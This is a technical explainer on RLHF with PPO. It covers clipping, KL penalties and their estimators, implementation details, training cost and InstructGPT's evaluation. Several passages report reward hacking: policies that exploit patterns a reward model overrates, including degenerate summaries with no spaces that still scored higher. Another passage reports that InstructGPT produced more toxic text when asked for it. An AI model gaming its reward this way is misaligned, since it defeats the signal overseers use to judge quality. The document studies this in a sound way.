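Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of Ziegler and colleagues' work, compares the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients plus a small constant. Even with the same setting, the PyTorch version effectively uses a much smaller constant early in training than the TensorFlow version in OpenAI's code, so its first steps are larger. On the same recorded data, with a clipping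 range of ε = 0.2, the largest probability ratio after two epochs was 1.81 with PyTorch and 1.23 with TensorFlow. Clipping applied 4.4 times as often with PyTorch, and the policy had moved about six times as far in KL divergence. The larger steps made little difference to the smallest GPT-2, but with the much larger GPT-2 XL, the KL divergence from the reference model spiked early in training, once to 17.5 nats.

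### Short steps and total distance

Clipping and RLHF's KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to another policy. Clipping compares the policy with the old policy that generated the current batch, which changes with every batch, while RLHF's penalty compares it with a fixed reference model. The notation adds to the confusion, since Schulman and colleagues also used β for the strength of their penalty on KL from the old policy.

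Small changes to the policy can therefore add up to a large one over many batches, and InstructGPT's training had 500. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and its ratio reaches exactly 1.2 in every batch. Its probability is 0.06 after 10 batches and 0.95 after 25. The ratio never left the clip range, yet the token is now 95 times as likely as under the reference model, and the log-ratio that enters the KL penalty has grown from 0 to 4.56 nats.

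The KL penalty can't replace clipping either, at least in the usual implementation. The training program calculates the penalty when it scores the rollouts and includes it in the reward. The advantages then stay fixed while the program updates the policy on that batch, so an update that moves the policy too far incurs no extra penalty until the next batch. By then the policy may be generating nonsense, and the next batch will be sampled from that policy.

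A clipped policy can still drift far from the reference model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs ended about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model and produced summaries with no spaces between words. At that β, a drift of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but the reward model's scores for these summaries rose by more than that. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

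The importance-sampling ratio can also use the reference model in place of the last policy. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They expected serious damage because the rollouts no longer came from the policy in the denominator, but they saw only some fluctuation late in training. Combined with the KL penalty, the change made training more stable but the final policy worse, as we would expect when the limit stays fixed around the reference model.

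### One iteration

PPO for a language model keeps four models in memory. In InstructGPT's largest run they were:

| Model | Output | Does PPO train it? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each possible next token | Yes | 175 billion |
| Reference model | The same, for comparison with the policy | No | 175 billion |
| Reward model | One score for a finished answer | No | 6 billion |
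| Value model | A predicted return at each token | Yes | 6 billion |

With Ouyang and colleagues' settings, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The program draws 512 prompts, and the policy writes an answer to each. The program stores the probability of every token the policy chose, which becomes the bottom of the ratio.
2. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished answer and gives a score.
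3. The reference model computes its own probability for each of those tokens, which gives the per-token KL penalties.
4. The value model predicts the return at each token, and the program combines the predictions, penalties and scores into advantages.
5. The program shuffles the 512 answers into eight minibatches of 64. For each minibatch, it recomputes the policy's token probabilities, forms the ratios and takes one step to increase the clipped objective. It also takes one step to reduce the value model's error.
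6. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one.

The three-token answer from earlier had advantages of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.10. If it falls in the first minibatch, its ratios are all 1 and clipping does nothing. If it falls in the fifth, the first four updates might already have moved its ratios to 1.05, 1.25 and 0.97. The first token then contributes 1.05 × 0.35 = 0.37 to the objective and the third contributes 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.10, and training makes both more likely. The second token's ratio is above the limit of 1.2, so it contributes 1.2 × 0.32 = 0.38 and adds no gradient.

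InstructGPT used each answer in only one update, so no answer was more than seven updates old when it was used. Other settings depend more on the probability ratio. Huang and colleagues, who closely followed Stiennon and colleagues' settings, made four passes over each batch of 512 without splitting it, so only the first of the four updates started from the same policy that had generated the answers.

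### InstructGPT's settings and compute

Ouyang and colleagues trained every policy for 256,000 episodes, over 500 iterations and 4,000 updates, so each policy answered each of the roughly 31,000 prompts about eight times on average. The clip range was 0.2. The learning rate started at a tenth of its peak, rose over the first ten iterations and then stayed constant. They also kept a moving average of the weights with a decay of 0.992. This average draws mainly on the most recent 125 or so versions of the weights, which smooths out noise from individual updates.

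The sampling temperature was 1, so the policy drew tokens according to its own probabilities. A lower temperature, such as the 0.7 that Huang and colleagues used, makes likely tokens even more likely. At any temperature other than 1, the program has to apply the same temperature when it calculates the log-probabilities. Otherwise the ratio and the KL penalty are calculated from a different distribution than the one that produced the text. When Hugging Face informally tested training without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

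OpenAI started PPO from a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned for two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in because the researchers found that it helped the later training. This copy was both the initial policy and the reference model. The SFT baseline in OpenAI's comparisons was a separate model, trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations.

They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One of these is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

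| Training of a 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 |
| SFT | 4.9 |
| PPO with pretraining updates | 60 |

PPO therefore took about 12 times as much compute as SFT but only 1.6% as much as pretraining. The figure of 60 is for the version of PPO that also trained on pretraining text, with eight pretraining examples for every episode, so PPO alone would have taken less compute. The table leaves out failed and exploratory runs, but Ouyang and colleagues state that the total including these runs was still a fraction of what it took to train GPT-3.

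### Details that affect the result

The equations omit many implementation details, some of which determine whether a run succeeds. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 from their reproduction. Using all of them, and a single learning rate for every stage and model size, they got results much like those OpenAI had reported. Larger models wrote better summaries, and the judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

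Several choices concern the token that marks the end of a text. To process answers of different lengths together, programs pad the short ones with filler tokens and exclude the filler from the loss. A common shortcut is to use the end token as the filler. The loss then excludes the real end tokens too, so the model isn't trained to stop. Huang and colleagues found that such models often kept writing, and used a separate padding token instead.

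The reward also depends on the end token, because the reward model's training loss applied only to its output at that token. Its outputs elsewhere mean little. On one summary, they were between about −7 and −2 for most of the text, then rose to 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end token. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end token has no valid score, so the program gives it −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

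But a fixed −1 penalizes unfinished answers only if finished ones usually score higher. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the SFT model's finished summary scores −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7. With scores like these, a policy at the start of training would score higher by not finishing. The rule could therefore encourage or discourage long answers depending on the reward model's zero point, which is one practical reason to shift the scores before PPO starts.

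Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so the ratios differ from 1 before any update and the KL penalty becomes noisy. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three stages, as Ziegler and colleagues had done for policy training.

Whitening the advantages means rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1, usually after subtracting their mean. This keeps the size of the updates steady when the scale of the rewards changes. If the three-token answer were the only text in a minibatch, its advantages of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.10 would become 0.84, 0.57 and −1.41. Training would then make the third token less likely, even though it did better than the value model predicted, because its advantage was below the mean. In a real minibatch with thousands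 of tokens, the mean acts almost like a constant baseline, so subtracting it adds very little bias.

Huang and colleagues whitened the advantages throughout, following standard practice, and did not report a comparison without it. They also tested whitening the rewards, which rescales them but leaves their mean unchanged. The judge preferred the resulting summaries less often than those produced without reward whitening, but they were also shorter. Among summaries of similar length, the judge preferred the two versions about equally often, so whitening the rewards probably mainly affected length.

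### Initialisation and stability

Zheng and colleagues tested different starting points for the policy and the value model. A policy that began as a pretrained model, without SFT, failed badly and lost much of its ability to write coherent text. The value model's starting point mattered less. Runs that started it from the reward model and runs that started it from the SFT model with a new output layer differed early on but converged to similar results. Value pretraining made the early updates steadier, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it in place of a gradual rise in the learning rate. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger effect on competition mathematics, perhaps because the answers were far longer.

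Zheng and colleagues also compared ways of keeping training stable over a longer run. Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation made no difference. Whitening the rewards and cutting off extreme values helped for a while, as did doing the same to the advantages, but some runs that looked stable were drifting more slowly towards the same collapse. Only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long. They chose the penalty because the bonus was very sensitive to its settings and didn't clearly work better.

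Zheng and colleagues recommend a version called PPO-max, which combines the KL penalty with whitened and clipped rewards, a pretrained value model, gradient clipping and updates on pretraining text. It ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. For most of the comparisons behind it, they used a subset of the Chinese data and stopped early, and they judged the results largely from training curves. The comparisons are therefore better evidence about what prevents collapse than about what produces the best answers. This may also be why reward whitening looks useful in their work but unhelpful in the work of Huang and colleagues, who measured the quality of the final summaries.

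### How to tell that a run is failing

Zheng and colleagues found that the reward is a poor guide to whether PPO training is improving a model's answers. In a plain PPO run, the reward rose and the training losses settled smoothly, but people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the answers. The policy had found patterns that the reward model overrated. A rising reward shows that the optimiser is working, and a falling value loss shows that the value model can predict the scores, but neither shows whether higher scores still mean better answers.

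They compared good and bad runs and found three more informative metrics. In the runs that collapsed, the KL divergence from the SFT model and the average answer length both rose sharply, while perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its own tokens, and is the exponential of their average negative log-probability. A policy that gives each token it writes a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.11. Perplexity drops when a policy settles on a few set patterns because it then assigns high probabilities to the tokens it writes.

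These numbers help detect failing runs, but they don't measure quality. Length and perplexity changed in much the same way early in every run, including the stable ones, so a change means little until it continues or speeds up. A policy can also improve without moving far from where it started. In one run with a KL penalty, answers improved considerably while the divergence stayed close to zero. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect serious failures but not rank two policies of similar quality, and that the field still needed a metric that could predict the final result during training.

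### Where the time goes

Each token the policy generates requires a full pass through the network, whereas the reward and reference models can process all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took 80% of the time in PPO training with a 7-billion-parameter model. During generation, the chips spend most of their time moving weights from memory rather than calculating, so generating many answers at once is far more efficient. But keeping four models on the same chips leaves little memory for this.

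Their system, OpenRLHF, places the models on separate groups of GPUs and uses specialised software for generation. For one pass over 1,024 prompts, the stages took:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters, 16 GPUs | 70 billion parameters, 32 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 263 s | 2,253 s |
| Copying new weights to the generation software | 4 s | 112 s |
| Scoring answers and computing log-probabilities | 33 s | 323 s |
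| Training the policy and value model | 171 s | 1,801 s |
| Total | 471 s | 4,489 s |

Generation still took at least half the time. The 70-billion-parameter run was 2.3 times as fast as one with DeepSpeed-Chat, an established alternative that the researchers tuned as well as they could. At that speed, InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes would take about 13 days on 32 GPUs.

Even with faster generation, training in the loop described so far can't begin until the policy has finished every answer in the batch. If 511 answers take 300 tokens and one takes 1,000, most of the hardware sits idle while the last one finishes. The problem has grown as developers train models to write long chains of reasoning and work through tasks with many steps. According to *ReFlow* (2026), generation time dominates reinforcement learning for language models and varies greatly with answer length.

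Many training systems in 2026 are therefore asynchronous. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual design, in which some machines generate answers continuously with their own copy of the policy. Other machines update the policy whenever enough answers are ready, then share the new weights. Neither group has to wait for the other, but some of the answers come from older versions of the policy.

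*DORA* (2026) limits how old these answers may be. If the limit is four versions, version 12 of the policy can train on answers from version 8 but not from version 7. The denominator of each ratio is the probability under the version that wrote the answer, so a single batch can involve several "old" policies. *DORA* uses GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value model, but the ratio works the same way.

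Old rollouts make the ratio more important and less reliable. Suppose version 8 gave a token a probability of 0.20, and version 12 gives it 0.26. The ratio is 1.3 before training on the answer has begun. If the advantage is positive, the token is already past the clip limit and contributes nothing to the update, so part of the computation used to generate the answer is wasted. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* notes that replacing the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer can make the gradient estimate much noisier, because that ratio can become very large for old rollouts, as in the example of 500 tokens that each became 2% more likely.

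The age limit is thus a compromise. *ReFlow* notes that with a low limit, the system still has to wait for the longest answers, and with a high one, the mismatch between policies can make training unstable. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that discarding the oldest answers would disproportionately remove hard problems from the training data, because hard problems tend to need long answers, which age more while the policy is still writing them. Its method gives full weight to the time a finished answer spends waiting, but weights generation time by how much the policy has changed on the text written so far.

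## Setting and measuring the KL constraint in practice

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over the whole training run, whereas clipping limits individual PPO updates. Developers can fix the penalty's coefficient β, which is the reward subtracted per nat of divergence, and accept whatever divergence results. Alternatively, they can choose a target divergence and adjust β until the policy reaches it.

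### Published values of β

Ziegler and colleagues fixed β for summarisation and set KL targets of 6 and 10 nats for the two style tasks. The later systems in this table used a smaller, fixed β. Meta published the Llama 2 values with its chat models in 2023.

| System | β | Cost of 10 nats, in points of reward | Scale of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | 1.0 | Variance of 1 on the reference model's text |
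| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | 0.3 | Variance of 1 on the reference model's text |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | 0.2 | Log-odds of a labeller's preference |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.1 | Whitened scores |
| Llama 2-Chat, 34 and 70 billion parameters | 0.005 | 0.05 | Whitened scores |
| Anthropic's first assistant | 0.001 | 0.01 | Log-odds of a labeller's preference |

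Ouyang and colleagues checked their choice of β against human ratings. Labellers gave poor ratings to policies trained with a β of 0 or 2, and the best ratings to those trained with about 0.01 to 0.02. At a β of 2, a KL divergence of 10 nats reduces the reward by 20 points, so the policy can hardly change.

Anthropic's researchers thought that their KL penalty might be unnecessary. Their policies usually stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, and a difference of 0.1 corresponds to only a 52.5% preference. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because stopping PPO before it reaches the optimum also restrains the policy, and Anthropic used larger reward models and retrained them on fresh comparisons.

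The values of β in the table are not directly comparable, because the reward scales differ and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Answer length also matters, because the divergence adds up over tokens while the reward model gives one score per answer. A divergence of 10 nats averages 0.42 nats per token over a 24-token continuation and 0.02 over a 500-token answer. A change in style that adds the same divergence at every token therefore adds about 20 times as much in total to the longer answer.

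When answers can be checked, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, which raises the success rate to 54%. The rate is 92% at β = 0.3 and almost 100% at β = 0.05. A β of 1 would prevent most of the possible improvement, even with a perfect reward.

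### Adjusting β to reach a target

Ziegler and colleagues sometimes found that runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. They therefore wrote a controller that changes β during training:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right) \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

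Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2. β rises by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. If the measured divergence were 6.6, the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1%.

The clip prevents one noisy measurement from changing β sharply, but it makes the controller slow. A divergence of 60 nats raises β by the same 2% as a divergence of 9 nats, and β needs 35 such steps to double. The controller also starts by moving β in the wrong direction for later training, because the divergence is zero at first and β falls by 2% per step until the policy gets near the target. After 50 of these steps, β would be at 36% of its starting value. If the policy then overshot the target, β would need about 51 steps to recover.

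This delay could make training unstable, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and occasionally saw PPO's performance drop suddenly. Their alternative algorithm, which has one main setting for KL control, had fewer such drops at a comparable final divergence. They list the controller's coefficients among the PPO settings that need careful tuning. But their algorithm also omits the probability ratio and clipping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the controller's effect.

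### Estimating KL from samples

The controller and the penalty both need a measurement of the divergence, which programs estimate from the tokens that the policy happened to choose. For one such token, let $u$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Schulman proposed three estimators in 2020, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives in an equivalent form:

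$$k_1 = -\log u \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2 \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The three wax answers show how they differ if we treat each answer as a single token. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The true divergence is 0.58 nats.

| | Policy's probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.2 | −1.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
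| With scraping | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full method | 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average over the policy's answers | | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, so its average is exactly right. But it is noisy, and a single sample can be negative although the divergence can't be. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average here is a third too high. The bias shrinks quickly as the two models get closer. For a policy that gives two answers 50% of the time each, against a reference of 55% and 45%, the average of k2 is 0.00505 and the true divergence is 0.00503.

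k3 adds u − 1 to k1. Under the policy, u averages 1, because the policy's probabilities cancel and the reference model's sum to 1. The addition therefore leaves the average unchanged. It also offsets much of the variation in k1, and it makes the estimate non-negative, because log u is never more than u − 1.

k3 is usually less noisy than k1, but not always. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The divergence is 0.69 nats. In 999 samples out of 1,000, k1 is 0.69 and k3 is only 0.19. In the remaining one, k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493. The average of k3 is still right, but a batch without the rare token gives far too low an estimate and a batch with it may give far too high a one.

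Some programs limit such extremes by clipping the log-ratio. A tighter clip reduces the noise from a limited number of prompts and rollouts, but it also changes the objective, which introduces an error that more samples can't remove. Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. If we clip the log-ratios of the wax answers to between −1 and 1, the standard deviation of k1 falls from 1.09 to 0.78, but its average also falls, from 0.58 to 0.30.

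### A good estimate can give a wrong gradient

An accurate estimate is enough for monitoring a run, but training needs the gradient of the divergence. For an estimator k, that gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}\big[k\, \nabla \log \pi\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big]$$

The first part of the gradient comes from the change in which answers the policy produces when its parameters change. The second comes from the change in the estimate k for any given answer. Subtracting the penalty from the reward, as in RLHF with PPO, treats k as a fixed number and computes only the first part. Adding the penalty to the loss and differentiating it computes only the second. GRPO, the variant of PPO without a value model, made it popular to add the penalty to the loss, usually with k3.

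With k1, the first part alone gives the correct gradient. The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero under the policy, so the second part vanishes. For the same reason, putting k1 in the loss only adds noise and does not pull the policy towards the reference model.

k3 gives a biased gradient in either position. In the loss, its gradient is (1 − u)∇log π, whose average is the gradient of the forward KL at each token instead of the reverse KL. k2 is the opposite case, because its value is biased but its gradient in the loss is log(π/π_ref)∇log π, the same expression that k1 gives in the reward. For a single choice, k2 in the loss is therefore correct.

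Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and a single parameter sets the policy's log-odds of A. In this table, a negative gradient means the penalty raises the probability of A back towards 0.8.

| Estimator and position | Gradient when the policy gives A 50% of the time | Gradient when it gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | −0.35 | −0.32 |
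| k1 in the reward | −0.35 | −0.32 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.35 | −0.32 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.05 | +0.38 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.30 | −0.70 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty in the last column pushes the policy further from the reference model. k3 is positive whether the policy gives an answer more often or less often than the reference model does. When the policy gives A only 10% of the time, k3 is 4.92 for A and 0.73 for B, so subtracting it from the reward penalizes A more than B and makes A even rarer.

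Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers mistakenly differentiate a KL estimate as a loss. They also found code that ignores the order of the tokens and so computes only part of the gradient. An early token affects the text that follows, and therefore the later penalties. PPO accounts for this effect when the penalty is in the reward, because each token's return includes the penalties after it, but a separate penalty on each token in the loss leaves the effect out.

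Moving the penalty into the reward creates a different problem for GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are all correct and their penalties are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The advantages would all be zero without the penalties, but become about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 with them. Halving β halves the penalties but leaves these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation halves too. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* therefore computes the advantages from the correctness rewards alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token onwards. In its main experiment with a large model, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

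Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They started with a tiny model of binary sequences whose exact gradient they could calculate. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with RLOO, using β values from 0.05 to 1:

- With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs without a penalty, as the zero average gradient predicts.
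- With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β.
- With k3 in the loss, training was stable despite the bias.
- With k1 in the reward, training was stable and the final models were better. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher than with k3 in the loss on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. These are relative improvements.

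The collapses are strong evidence against two of the four combinations. The comparison between the two stable ones is less clear because they restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β. In the table above, k3 in the loss pulls more than twice as hard as the exact gradient once the policy has moved far from the reference. Since both versions did better with a smaller β, part of the gap may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its bias. The result supports the usual RLHF recipe with PPO, which subtracts k1 from the reward, although the experiments used checkable rewards and no PPO.

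### Pretraining updates and the alignment tax

Even a correctly computed KL penalty didn't preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that after PPO, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. They call this an "alignment tax", meaning the ability a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to do what people want. A high tax is a problem because it gives people a reason to use a more capable model without that training.

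Their remedy, which they called PPO-ptx, was to keep training on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text during PPO. It adds a term to the objective:

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

For each minibatch, the program computed the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, multiplied the pretraining gradient by a coefficient γ of 27.8, and applied the sum. Training used eight pretraining examples per episode, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, human ratings were better in preliminary results, but training took several times as long.

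These are the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt included worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

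The pretraining updates reversed most of the losses and made little difference to labellers' preferences. The main exception was DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. The SFT baseline scored only 15.8 there, so most of that loss probably came from training on demonstrations. The updates also lowered the smallest model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave true answers to 55% of the questions after plain PPO but only 30% after PPO-ptx, slightly less than GPT-3 of the same size.

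A larger β did not work as a substitute for pretraining updates. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without those updates and with GPT-3 as the reference, raising β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, sharply reduced the reward but never fully restored scores on DROP and SQuADv2. Adding pretraining updates with a γ of 20 or more restored both scores on the same model.

A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers the policy generates for training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. Only about 18% of those prompts were for classification or question answering. The policy can stay close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts while its performance on a reading test changes, because the same parameters determine both. Pretraining updates act directly on a much wider range of text, but they don't stop the decline indefinitely. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled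 the length of training for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on both benchmarks started above GPT-3's and slipped slightly below.

### Refreshing the reference model

When developers train in several rounds, they can keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy. Replacing it resets the measured divergence to zero, so each round starts with no penalty.

Under the formula for the optimal policy, each round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β). If the reward model stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, two rounds loosen the restraint as much as halving β in a single round. For the wax answers at β = 1, the full method's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.59 after the first round and 0.93 after the second. Ten rounds at β = 10 would have the same result as one round at β = 1. A small divergence in the latest round therefore doesn't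 show that the policy is still close to the original model. This looser restraint makes more sense if developers also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds.

Zhang's method for asynchronous training is the extreme case of refreshing the reference model. It penalizes drift from whichever version of the policy generated each answer, so it doesn't need a separate reference model. Like clipping, this penalty limits how far the policy moves in each step but not how far it moves in total.

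### Dropping the penalty for checkable tasks

Many recent recipes for training on mathematics and code omit the KL penalty, as did Yuan and colleagues' experiments with PPO on competition mathematics. A program that checks the final answer is as accurate on unusual text as on familiar text, as long as the policy can't exploit flaws in the check. A policy that learns to write thousands of tokens of reasoning may also have to move far from its starting point. Dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

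Shah and colleagues' results partly support this choice. When each update used fresh answers, a smaller β gave better results with both stable versions of the penalty. But the penalty helped when the training data were stale. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, at three levels of staleness. Runs without a penalty were unstable, whereas a β of 0.005 kept training stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. They add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

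With a learned reward, the case for a restraint is stronger. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still penalise KL divergence from a reference model, while other restraints tend to appear in one model and vanish from the next. Tang and colleagues derive a limit on how much the reward model's errors can grow as the policy drifts. If the reward model learned from the reference model's answers to the same kinds of prompt, its average error on the policy's answers is at most its root-mean-square error on the training answers multiplied by

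$$\sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}$$

For the wax policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, this factor is 1.7. For a policy that always gives the full method, it is 3.2, because the reference model gave that answer 10% of the time. If the policy always gave an answer that the reference model would give once in a million times, the factor would be 1,000, and the limit would offer almost no protection.

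## What the training changes in instruction following and conversation

OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT was the most detailed early test of what RLHF with PPO does to a model's answers.

### How OpenAI tested InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues took test prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and asked labellers to judge different models' answers. The labellers had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what each customer wanted. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with 95% confidence intervals:

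| InstructGPT compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with example questions and answers in the prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

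FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the SFT model, which had learned from only about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. This is probably because about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and far fewer asked for classification or question answering.

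The test prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar. They also hired a second group of labellers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did.

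The prompted version of GPT-3 is a weaker baseline than it may seem. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good example prompts, and the team used the one that got the highest score from the reward model. A longer search might have narrowed the gap between prompted GPT-3 and the models trained with PPO.

### What SFT achieved and what PPO added

SFT alone beat prompted GPT-3. The comparison with the SFT model best measures what the later steps added. A 73.4% preference corresponds to a gap of about 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale.

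The SFT model was a reasonably strong baseline. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving, so the researchers kept training and chose the final version by its reward model score. But the PPO model also drew on labellers' rankings, so the result shows that rankings and PPO together improved on SFT, not that PPO was the best way to use the rankings.

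These win rates do not combine as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, so a win rate against one baseline is a poor guide to the win rate against another. The SFT model beat the FLAN model 70% of the time, and InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time. From these rates, the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it did so 78% of the time. For T0, the formula predicts 88% and the actual figure was 79%. One possible explanation is that some labels are close to random, which pulls very one-sided results towards 50%.

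Labellers also found that InstructGPT attempted the wrong task less often than GPT-3 and more often obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising a document, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This improvement reflects SFT and PPO together, because the comparison is with the pretrained model.

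### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to do so, while GPT-3 was more likely to confidently state something false.

The results on toxicity depended on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that may lead a model to write something offensive. When the prompt also asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. We would expect this from the training, in which labellers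 put helpfulness to the user first, so the model learned to follow bad requests as well as good ones.

The SFT model was the least toxic, but labellers liked its continuations least and found that they followed poorly from the openings. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many of them were very short or degenerate. A low toxicity score can therefore mean that a model has written very little.

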